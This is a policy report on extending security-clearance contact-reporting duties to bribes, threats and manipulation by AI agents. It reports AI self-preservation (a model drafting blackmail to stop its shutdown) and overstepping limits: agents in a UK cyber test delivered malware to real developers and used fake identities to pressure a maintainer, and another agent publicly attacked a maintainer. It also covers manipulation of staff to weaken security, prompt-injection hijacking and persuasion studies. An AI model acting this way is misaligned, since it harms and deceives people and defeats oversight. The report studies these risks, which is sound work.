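# Designing a duty to disclose inducements offered by AI systems

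## What is a contact-reporting duty, and how would it apply to AI systems?

A contact-reporting duty requires people in sensitive posts to tell a designated office when somebody tries to recruit, bribe or pressure them. They must report the approach even if they refuse it. Governments impose this duty on holders of security clearances, mostly to find out early what foreign intelligence services are after and whom they are targeting. Whether a similar duty could cover offers made by AI systems is a newer question. An invented case illustrates what such a duty would have to deal with.

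An engineer works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. She looks after the servers that store a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. She gets a message from an AI agent, an AI system that can send email, run code and make payments with limited human direction. The agent offers her $20,000 for a credential that opens the servers, and she deletes the message. Reporting the offer would take her an hour or two, and she might worry about how the security team would see her afterwards, while staying silent has no downside for her. But if she stays silent, the agent, or whoever runs it, can make the same offer to a colleague without the security team knowing that the attempts have started.

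### What the American directive requires

The US rule on this subject is a directive known as SEAD 3, in force since 12 June 2017. The Security Executive Agent (2017), a role held by the Director of National Intelligence, issued it for people who have access to classified information or hold a sensitive position, including contractors. Much of it concerns private life, such as foreign travel, foreign bank accounts, marriages and arrests. It also requires them to report any attempted "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain classified information, or other information that the law specifically forbids them to disclose, "regardless of means". (Elicitation is drawing information out of someone in what looks like ordinary conversation.) The directive states this duty in the same words for people cleared to Secret and people cleared to Top Secret.

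This wording dates from 2017, but it suits AI cases fairly well. An attempt is enough to trigger the duty, and whoever or whatever makes the approach need not be foreign or, as the clause is written, human. The phrase "regardless of means" also leaves little room to argue that an email from a program does not count when an in-person approach from a stranger would.

The report has seven items, which the reporter fills in as far as they are available: the dates, the names of the individuals involved, the nature of the incident, the method of contact, the electronic address, the type of information sought, and the background and current state of the matter. Our engineer could complete most of these, but she would have no name to give, and the electronic address might be the most useful item. No item covers which AI system sent the message or whose purpose it served, since in 2017 a name would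 normally have shown who was behind the contact.

Reports go to the head of the agency that sponsors the person's clearance, or to someone the head designates. In practice, that means the agency's security office, where *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*, a page from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), directs employees. The sponsoring agency must then determine whether the matter threatens national security and share relevant information with counterintelligence or law enforcement officials. Cleared contractors' facilities submitted more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports in fiscal year 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026).

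Someone who fails to report faces administrative action, which can include losing their clearance. The directive sets no fine or prison term, but for a person whose job requires a clearance, losing it will often mean losing the job. Two other clauses could expose a bribe after someone has taken it. People with a Top Secret clearance must report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, and everyone the directive covers must report a colleague's unexplained affluence to the agency. If the engineer had held a Top Secret clearance and accepted the $20,000, she would have had to report the money whether it came from a person or an AI system.

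SEAD 3 falls short of her case because its trigger protects information, and a password to a private company's server is ordinarily not classified. Most engineers at private companies also hold no clearance. Suppose the agent had instead asked her to approve a release without the last safety test, or to leave a monitoring tool switched off over a weekend. She would disclose no secret, so the clause on enticement would not apply even if she were fully cleared. An AI version would therefore need to protect what one might call sensitive acts. These are acts and decisions that someone's position gives them the power to take and that other people rely on being free of hidden influence, such as handing over a credential or approving a release.

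The directive also requires covered people to report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity, whatever the approacher wants. The definition of such an entity extends to organisations or persons that try to influence US policy or disrupt US systems. If the agent's principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts) is a foreign intelligence service, contact with the agent plausibly counts as contact with the service, but the recipient has to know or suspect the connection. If an agent acts for nobody and pursues a goal its developers never intended, there is no foreign service for the recipient to suspect.

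### Contact that merely seems odd

In Australia, under the Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, state employees should report contact with anyone, foreign or not, that seems "suspicious, unusual or persistent" in any way or becomes ongoing, even if they don't know what the other party wants. Signs that may arouse suspicion include excessive interest in the employee's work or social life and offers of inappropriate gifts or hospitality. Such contact may come through routes including email requests, unsolicited phone calls and social networking sites. A report gives the time and place, the contact's name, nationality and position if known, how the contact began, a summary of the conversation, and any follow-up the two sides arranged. It goes to a director in the state government, who may pass it to Victoria Police and to ASIO, Australia's domestic security service.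 Employees should report even if they gave nothing away, because one report can help show a pattern across several.

Only Victoria uses the word "anyone". AGSVA, the federal agency that vets people for security clearances, requires clearance holders to report suspicious, unusual, persistent, regular or ongoing contact, but only with foreign nationals. ASIO manages the wider federal scheme. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Declarable Circumstances* (2024), the scheme helps ASIO identify intelligence activity and hostile activity against Australia. ASIO also asks staff of companies and universities to report concerns to their own security manager first, and to use its online portal if they don't have one or the concern remains unresolved.

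An advantage of the Victorian trigger in an AI case is that the engineer does not have to decide whether the agent was trying to obtain protected information, or who sent it. An offer of $20,000 from an unknown program is unusual, which is enough to require a report. But the criteria "ongoing" and "persistent" also cover routine uses of software. An AI assistant that someone uses at work every day is in ongoing contact with its user by design, and a scheduling agent that sends a third reminder is persistent. Read literally, the criteria would require staff to report many of the ordinary tools they work with.

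Victoria's officials dealt with a similar problem in human contacts by exempting employees from reporting official meetings if someone produces a formal record of the topics discussed, such as minutes. A duty covering AI systems could similarly exempt conversations with a system if the employer has approved it and logs its conversations. But minutes circulate among people who attended the meeting or care about the subject, while a chat log may go unread, leaving the security office unaware of any offer in it. The exemption would therefore probably have to exclude offers of personal benefit.

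### Inducement, coercion, persuasion, deception

SEAD 3 names five kinds of approach without defining them, and the Victorian protocol relies on how a contact feels. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful vocabulary for AI systems. It examines how a misaligned AI system, one that pursues a goal contrary to what its developers or users intend, might manipulate employees of the company that built it, and it sorts the methods by what each one changes.

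An AI system induces a person to act by offering a benefit that makes the act worthwhile. Coercion, which includes blackmail, uses a threat of harm instead. Persuasion works on beliefs or values through argument and rhetoric. It may give reasons that are at least superficially valid, or it may exploit emotional, social or cognitive biases. Deception creates a false belief that leads to the act, either through a false statement or by omitting evidence that would have corrected the belief.

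The $20,000 offered to the engineer is an inducement. A threat to publish her private messages would be coercion. Arguing that the model on her servers can suffer and deserves to be free would be persuasion, and impersonating her manager in a message would be deception. Real approaches can combine these. For example, an agent with no money might promise her $20,000, which Dassanayake and colleagues class as deceptive inducement. A reporting duty should treat empty and real promises alike, because the recipient cannot tell them apart and either can lead her to act.

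The same paper contains the scenario closest to the engineer's. An AI system deployed inside a frontier developer promises an employee some future reward in return for help weakening the security around the system. The paper argues that such companies attract talented and highly ambitious staff, and that a small fraction of them might agree if the personal gain were extreme. It presents this as a possibility and reports no actual case.

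Of the four methods, inducement and coercion are the natural core of a duty to report, because someone who receives an offer or a threat generally knows it. Dassanayake and colleagues expect both kinds of incentive to be relatively easy to spot. Successful deception goes unnoticed by its target, so a duty to report it would catch only failed attempts. Persuasion is also a poor fit, because giving good reasons for a course of action is a large part of what people want from an AI system. Inducement is harder to cover than coercion, since the person who has to report the offer may welcome it.

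### Why private offers can divide a group

So far the engineer has made her decision alone. Dividing a sensitive act among several people can fail badly as a safeguard, though organisations often do it because they expect three officials to be harder to bribe than one.

Suppose three officials vote on a measure that needs two votes to pass. Each loses 10 if it passes (in money, reputation or anything else measurable), so left alone they would vote it down. An outsider wants it to pass. If a single official had sole charge of the decision, the outsider would have to pay that official 10 to make up for the loss.

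Now the outsider offers each of the three 0.01 for a yes vote. An official who expects the other two to accept knows that the measure will pass whatever she does. She will lose the 10 anyway, so she may as well take the 0.01. If all three think this way, the measure passes for 0.03. The scheme is weak because it depends on these expectations. An official who thinks that exactly one of the others will vote yes will see her own vote as decisive and refuse the offer.

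A small addition removes the weak point. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó describes it in an early draft of his article on the subject, Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*. The outsider promises each official 0.01 for a yes vote, plus the full 10 if that vote turns out to be decisive. Each official then faces these results:

| The other two vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no (the measure fails either way) | 0 | 0.01 |
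| One yes, one no (her vote decides) | 0 | −10 + 10 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Both yes (the measure passes either way) | −10 | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

In every row, an official gains at least 0.01 more by voting yes than by voting no. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the outsider never has to pay the 10. Together, the officials have lost 30 and received 0.03. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), the published version of this argument, states that the result depends on the outsider being able to reward decisive votes differently from the rest.

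The result in the table does not depend on secrecy. If each official read her offer aloud to the other two, voting yes would still leave her better off in every row. Dal Bó notes that the result holds when the offers are public, and that publicity can even give the outsider more room for manipulation. The three officials could also talk it over and promise one another to vote no, but each would gain by breaking the promise unless something bound her to it.

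In this setting, a bribe still works when everybody knows about it. A reporting duty would therefore achieve nothing here unless disclosure led to something that changed the incentives.

A sanction raises the price of buying the measure. Suppose each official who votes yes faces a personal penalty of 4, whatever the result. The outsider must now compensate all three officials for that penalty, and on Dal Bó's formula the price rises from almost nothing to about 12. Each further point of penalty adds 3 to the price until the penalty reaches 20, after which buying two votes outright is cheaper. The officials can also raise the price by making a binding agreement in advance that anyone who votes yes must pay those who vote no. They can raise it as high as their own means and their power to enforce the agreement allow.

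The group can also change its voting rule. When a measure needs all three votes, every official is decisive and the outsider has to pay each of them the full 10. Dal Bó considers officials who can switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If any one of them can demand the switch, the bribe costs 30 in total. If all three must agree to it, the outsider need only pay one official about 10 to object. A reporting scheme could use this by having a single credible report move the decision to a stricter rule or to different people, though this is an inference from the model, and Dal Bó does not discuss reporting duties. The same reasoning applies to ordinary technical controls. A rule that two particular engineers must both sign off on a change already makes each of them decisive, while a rule that accepts any two of three reviewers does not.

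The example has limited reach because it is a theorem about people who calculate perfectly and believe what the outsider tells them. The promise of 10 never has to be paid, but it works only if the officials trust it. If they doubt it, they expect to lose by voting yes in the middle row. Dal Bó has in mind a large corporation that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. An AI agent that appeared last week has no such reputation. If the outsider can offer only a fixed sum for a yes vote, being sure of the result costs about 20, twice the price of a single decision-maker, which restores the ordinary intuition that a group is harder to buy than one person.

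However, expectations can partly substitute for credible promises. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a later paper on the same problem, draws on testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's attempts to bribe a jury. It concludes that Hoffa was apparently trying to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believes this thinks her own vote makes no difference and sells it cheaply. A report would help directly here, because jurors who told each other what they had heard could find out that the claim was false. It would help in the same way if an AI agent told each of three reviewers, in separate conversations, that the other two had agreed.

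### Whether anyone has adopted an AI version

Searches of the web, research papers and news up to November 2026 found no government or laboratory that had adopted or formally proposed a duty to report offers from AI systems. However, some laboratory may have such a duty in its internal staff rules.

The closest government equivalent is addressed to the organisation that runs an AI agent, not the person the agent approaches. On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices centre on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its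 operator set. The examples include unauthorised communication with outsiders and unauthorised payments, so an offer of $20,000 that an agent made to the engineer of its own accord might well qualify. The same offer made on a criminal's orders would not, because the definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. The practices advise the organisation to set up channels for incoming reports, which the engineer could perhaps use, but she has no duty to.

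Whistleblower law also differs from a contact-reporting duty in that it protects employees who choose to report, rather than requiring them to. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill, would only bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully disclose wrongdoing to the government. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it an advantage that the bill would impose no affirmative obligations on the companies. Among researchers, Dassanayake and colleagues come closest to proposing a contact-reporting duty. In part of one sentence in an appendix on future work, they recommend that companies train employees to report suspected manipulation by an AI system.

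## Have AI systems offered people inducements?

The best-documented cases of AI systems putting improper pressure on people involve threats, false identities and argument. No system in these cases offered somebody money, status or a favour for an improper act, so the engineer's $20,000 remains an invented example. It is plausible, though, because AI agents already pay people for ordinary tasks through at least one online marketplace. Whether there would be anything to report under a disclosure duty depends on how closely the known cases resemble hers.

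### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, produced the closest case by accident. In late July 2026, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. They tried seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 of the runs, took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

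Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes the worst run, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional network, and coincidental matches led it to two developers and a public software project unrelated to the test. The agent reasoned that the simulated network would automatically download the project's next release, so malicious code in that release would give it access. But new code enters such a project only when a maintainer, the person in charge of it, approves the change, and everyone who installs the software relies on that approval.

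The agent submitted what looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning on the project's page. Reuters (2026) reconstructed what followed from archived messages and emails. The agent replied from its first account that the change was harmless. It then opened a second account under the name of an invented engineer in Germany, and used it to vouch for the change and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He also thought the agent was human, because it was lying to him. The maintainer rejected the change.

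The agent also approached the developers privately. Gooding counts five file transfers sent under invented names. Two carried malware, and the other three contained arguments that the maintainer should approve and release the change. The institute could not determine whether anyone opened the files.

AISI's summary describes pressure and deception but mentions no payment. An attempted bribe would probably appear in the institute's longer technical report, but Gooding's account of that report mentions no offer of money, work or any other reward to the maintainer. Nor do The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* or the passages that Willison (2026) quotes. The closest thing to an offer came when one agent left public messages proposing collaboration to any other AI agents working on the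 same challenge. A maintainer does benefit from a bug fix, but here the fix was meant to disguise the malware, not to reward the maintainer for approving it.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, so no agent had to escape from anything. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. Gooding notes that this error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI does not think the error fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved this way even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). AISI found no resulting harm and no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

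People disagree about whose initiative this was. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who read the prompt that the institute published, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a wish. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying that people asked a system to hack and it did. She worries that talk of an AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident.

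This seems right, but it matters more for blame than for reporting, because the maintainer faced the same invented colleagues whether the agent had broken a rule or done something the rules didn't cover. The dispute does show that attribution has more than two possible answers. The institute set a legitimate task, and the agent pursued it by means that the institute would have forbidden. A report form that allowed only for a criminal's agent or a system with a secret goal of its own would fit this case, the best-known one, badly.

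### Did the agent treat the people as real?

When it first reported, the institute could not say how far the agent had recognised that it was dealing with real people. In reasoning that iTnews quotes from the technical report, the agent wrote that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), researchers at the institute, later tested this directly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks an agent works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real human with no connection to the test, then let the agent continue with a simulator standing in for the internet. Separately, they asked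 the model whether an attack would hurt anyone and whether the rules of the test allowed it.

Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence to the summary, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with 16 pieces of evidence, it still carried on attacking in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

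Järviniemi and colleagues think this fits "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions, but for three of the six the gap was no longer clear when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has yet to review the incident.

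If the finding holds, an AI system's assurance that it would never pressure a real person is poor evidence of what it will do during a hard task. A company could not safely rely on such assurances instead of reports from its staff.

One bad run is little evidence of how common the behaviour is. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tried to measure its frequency in OpenAI's models with 100 invented scenarios, again with the filters off and every outside person and system simulated. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. To win over the simulated maintainers, Astra used fake identities, misleading explanations and sometimes a few harmless initial contributions. The paper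 describes no offers of reward.

These percentages need careful interpretation. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues accept that some of its behaviour may have resulted from recognising a simulation. The wording of the task also had a large effect. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, adding a line that said anything not listed as in scope was out of scope cut the attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

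### Threats

A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic had looked for threats on purpose. They placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies as email agents that had access to company data and could send messages without anyone's approval. The Decoder describes the best-known scenario, in which the agent had information that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he stopped the shutdown, although nobody had prompted it to do harm. VentureBeat reports that the highest blackmail rate for any model was 96%.

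The 96% figure describes how one model behaved in a scenario that left it almost no other way to reach its goal and gave it a secret it could use. It does not estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anybody. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers found leading models would normally refuse harmful requests, and made harmful choices when they could not reach their goals without unethical behaviour.

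The design also limits what the experiment can show about bribes. The agent had a damaging fact about the manager and a way to send it, but in the published descriptions it had no budget and nothing the manager wanted. A matching test for inducement would give the agent a payment tool, put the manager in debt, and leave his secrets out of the mailbox. Such a test would be cheap to run, and its result would be more directly relevant to a reporting duty than another round of blackmail scenarios.

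Newer models appear to do better on the original tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on them, so the 2025 rates should not be applied to current systems. The paper itself looks for other failures in simulated workplaces. In one of its four main case studies, models coached people to disclose confidential information, which is close to what a recruiter does, except that the models offered advice rather than rewards. In another simulation, a user decided to blackmail a fellow board member into a vote, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro helped by finding a confidential personnel file. These results do not show how often such failures occur, because the researchers deliberately searched for failures and tuned the scenarios to find them.

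Lynch and colleagues also describe a case that arose in ordinary use rather than in an evaluation. An autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personalised attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. It ran on OpenClaw, a tool that gives an agent broad permissions for personal use. The agent carried out the harm without first threatening it, but it had the same aim as a threat, which was to penalise a person with the power of approval for refusing.

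### Persuasion with real money

The most careful measurements concern persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last, which involved real money, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, while a comparison group chatted about an unrelated topic. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes, and their firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

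The fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence, compared with the unrelated chat. A typical conversation took ten minutes.

The number of claims the AI systems made seems to explain much of their advantage, at least in the experiments on political opinions, where they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered little, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

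None of this was an inducement. The researchers told the system to persuade, the cause was respectable, and the participants gave money away instead of receiving any. They were also volunteers in an online study with at most £1 at stake, so the result is weak evidence that the same system could persuade an engineer to hand over a credential. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system might use persuasion on its auditors, but they did not test this.

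About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. Even a short-lived effect could matter for sensitive acts, since approving a release takes a minute and may be hard to undo. The larger difficulty for a reporting duty is that a system that can persuade people by argument doesn't need to offer them inducements. A duty that covers only offers and threats would leave out argument, the method with the strongest evidence behind it, and an engineer who changed her mind after a good conversation would see nothing to report.

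### The missing case

One agent in ordinary use came close to making business offers. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called "Kai Gritun", which opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 software projects within two weeks. Several projects accepted its code without knowing that an AI system had written it. The agent then began sending maintainers unsolicited emails. TechNadu treats these as commercial solicitation, which is not bribery. However, someone planning a bribe might also begin by gaining some standing with the people who approve code and then writing to maintainers privately, as this agent did.

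Sorted by method, the cases look like this:

| Method | Case | Setting | Who chose the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment or other benefit for an improper act | None | – | – |
| Threat or reprisal | Blackmail of a manager | Simulation | The model, in a scenario that left it few other options |
| Threat or reprisal | Blackmail of a board member | Simulation | The user |
| Threat or reprisal | Published attack on a matplotlib maintainer | Ordinary use | The agent |
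| Persuasion | Donations to Save the Children | Experiment with real people | The researchers |
| Deception and social pressure | Invented colleagues in the British test | Evaluation that reached real people | The agent, on a task its operator had set |

The empty first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because few offers would have become known even if AI systems had made a fair number of them by now. The British incident came to light because the institute's security team noticed traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Demir's warning was public because the agent had submitted its code in public. A private email offering money would not be discovered in either of these ways. A recipient who accepts the offer has strong reason to hide it, while one who refuses usually has no duty to tell anybody and may assume, as Demir did, that a human was behind it.

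The sender's messages would show an offer even if its recipient never mentioned it. The institute's staff reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. Even without any money, the Mythos 5 agent could have invented a payment as easily as it had invented a colleague. In the published accounts it never did, which suggests that bribery is not the first thing such an agent tries on a software maintainer. This evidence is thin, because most of it comes from one agent in one run. By August the institute had also scanned about 40,000 older test runs for similar behaviour, according to iTnews, and those records would be a good place to look for offers.

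AI systems could plausibly offer people inducements, but no case has been documented. Coercion and deception of real people by AI systems have each happened at least once without anyone asking for them. Researchers have measured AI persuasion well, but only where they had asked the systems to persuade.

### Before the first case, or after it?

One can argue from this record that a duty to report AI inducements would be premature. Governments wrote their contact-reporting rules with long experience of how foreign intelligence services recruit people. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems, so anyone drafting a rule would have to guess what an offer looks like. A bad guess would produce many useless reports from people who deal with AI systems all day.

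The known incidents also had more direct remedies. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in that summer's incidents was a lack of monitoring. He is wary of rushing to legislate after each incident, and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate problems in testing. The effect of one extra line in the experiment by Souly and colleagues also supports using more direct remedies. Controls on the agent can prevent an approach, whereas a report can be made only after someone has received one.

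But those controls depend on an operator who wants to use them. The institute could watch its own agents, and has since begun to do so more closely. A criminal who runs an agent will not use such controls, and neither will a careless owner who leaves one running over a weekend. In those cases the recipient may be the only person who knows about the approach and has a reason to mention it.

Much of the argument for acting early is that a reporting duty would not only respond to AI offers but also be one of the few ways to find out whether they occur. It is somewhat circular to wait for a documented case before asking anyone to report one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, expects more incidents in which agents use methods nobody authorised, and says researchers do not yet know how to stop them. If he is right, the first serious offer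 may go to someone who does not know it is worth reporting.

The early version could also take little effort, and it would not need a statute. The American directive can already be read to cover approaches by software, so an agency could confirm this for people with clearances in a short notice. A frontier developer could add a paragraph to its security rules.

There is a case for creating the duty before any AI system is known to have offered an inducement, because agents have already used related tactics. One agent used invented people to pressure a maintainer into giving an approval, and another punished a maintainer for withholding one. An agent with a payment tool could try to get an approval with money, without needing any new capability. Without evidence of such related behaviour, the argument for acting before the first case would be insufficient, since it would justify a duty to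 report any danger that somebody can imagine.

On balance, the evidence supports starting early and on a small scale, by telling people in a few sensitive posts to report offers and threats from AI systems through their existing security office. It does not support a general law, or new penalties for failing to report a kind of event that nobody has yet recorded. The case for firmer measures would be stronger if an offer to an employee with access to model weights were confirmed, and weaker if agents in a series of tests had money to spend and never tried to bribe anyone.

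## How can a recipient tell that an offer came from an AI system?

The example assumes the engineer knows that the $20,000 offer came from an AI agent. With a real message, she often could not tell. If her duty to disclose covered only offers from AI systems, she would then have to decide whether to report the offer without knowing whether the duty applied.

A recipient may need to work out three things: whether a machine wrote the message, which system it was, and whose purpose it served. The style of an email might convince her that a language model wrote it, but not tell her which company's model it was or who was running it. She might also recognise the account of a supplier's AI purchasing agent without knowing whether anyone at the supplier wanted it to make the offer.

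Purpose is the hardest to establish, because there are at least four possibilities. The agent's principal may have told it to make the offer. The agent may have exceeded its instructions, for example by deciding to buy a password when its principal had only asked it to obtain some data. The British agent that invented colleagues to vouch for its code comes closest to this. An outsider may have hijacked the agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working on something else. Or a human may have written the message and posed as an agent, perhaps to make the offer look like a test or a glitch.

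The same email could come from an agent whose principal ordered a bribe, an agent that overstepped, a hijacked agent, or a human posing as an agent. A security office would handle these cases differently. It would try to identify a principal who had ordered a bribe, and it would warn an owner whose agent had overstepped. The owner of a hijacked agent is also a victim and might help to find the attacker. If a human had posed as an agent, the office would treat the offer as ordinary bribery.

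### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as taking photographs at a particular place or making a delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 task postings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Their study shows that a recipient may learn little about who is making an offer, even on a site built for AI agents.

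People can post tasks through the website, while software can post them with an API key, a code that lets a program send commands to the site, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI agents to outside tools. The account identifier on each posting shows which route was used. Of the 303 postings, 204 came through the website, 52 through API keys and 47 through MCP, so 99 postings, or 32.7%, came through the two software routes.

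Each posting also had a field for the type of poster. It read "human" in 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels, so workers could not have used it to tell whether software was involved.

However, a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI system decided to post a task. A person can use an API key directly or approve what an MCP agent does. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 tasks, with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three display names, including "Claude". One series of postings gave workers a results address that works only on the poster's own computer. A program that collects answers automatically might produce such an address by mistake, but a person would be unlikely to give it to a stranger.

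These signs are good evidence of software but weaker evidence of an AI agent acting on its own, because a short script could just as quickly post a list of tasks that a person had written.

The 32.7% figure is a lower bound for programmatic posting because software can also post through a web browser. The site would record those postings as coming from the website, so some of the 204 website postings may be automated too. The share posted by autonomous AI systems could be higher than 32.7% if many agents used browsers, or much lower if people controlled most of the API keys.

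In their study, Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence that people used the site's automation for abuse, but only suggestive evidence that agents went beyond what their owners had approved. For example, an account called "Cursor Agent" hired people for programming work, possibly without the developer's knowledge. They saw no hijacked agents, though they think the site's design would allow hijacking.

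A recipient would find it hard to rule out a human posing as an agent. One MCP account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar consider the technical detail and rapid posting consistent with an autonomous author, but a person looking for attention could have produced both.

Some of the postings offered money for clearly improper acts, such as creating accounts in bulk or, for $60 an hour, impersonating a software engineer in job interviews. They come close to the case this report lacks, in which an AI system offers an inducement. But nobody has shown that an AI system chose any of these tasks, and the workers held no position of trust that the money might have led them to abuse.

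Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules that flagged signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact through WhatsApp or Telegram, and low pay combined with a large number of places. Together the rules caught 52 postings, of which the researchers counted 51 as abusive and one as a false positive.

This result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 postings and never tried them on new ones. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the study's six categories of abuse contain only 35 postings, but it reports that the rules correctly caught 51. None of the seven rules considers whether the poster is a human or a machine, which matters for a reporting duty. They look at what the posting asks for and on what terms, which the recipient also knows.

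### Can people recognise an AI correspondent?

Most studies find that people do little better than guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17, the researchers were not confident that people beat chance, and in six they concluded that people did. In one study, 21 security professionals, perhaps the nearest match to the engineer's colleagues, judged 57% of phishing-related cases correctly.

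Live conversation gives people more evidence, but it does not reliably help them identify an AI system. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* describes an experiment in which judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked the older GPT-4o only 21% of the time. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.5 and are unlikely to be easier to detect if they have similar instructions.

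Experience with AI may help with some kinds of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. But *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that in the Turing-test experiment, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who did well. The results may differ because a published text gives a reader far more evidence than a five-minute chat. An engineer at an AI company probably reads a lot of AI-written prose, but a three-line email offering her money might contain nothing that identifies it as AI-written.

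A warning seems to matter more. Ramos includes a study of 21 women in which participants warned that their chat partner might be an AI system judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those not warned. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the result fits what *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports about ordinary correspondence. Recipients there get no warning, and they assume that a human wrote the message unless they learn otherwise.

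*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) shows that this assumption can last for a week. In an experiment on online scams, 22 volunteers texted two partners for a week without knowing that one was an AI system. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partner persuaded 18%. Some volunteers had briefly suspected the AI system, but nearly all of them decided that it was human, and one who had asked it about this accepted its explanation.

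Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI system, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. The paper attributes this to hindsight. Choosing between two candidates may also be easier than suspecting one unprompted. Either way, the volunteers had noticed clues but did not act on them until somebody told them what to look for.

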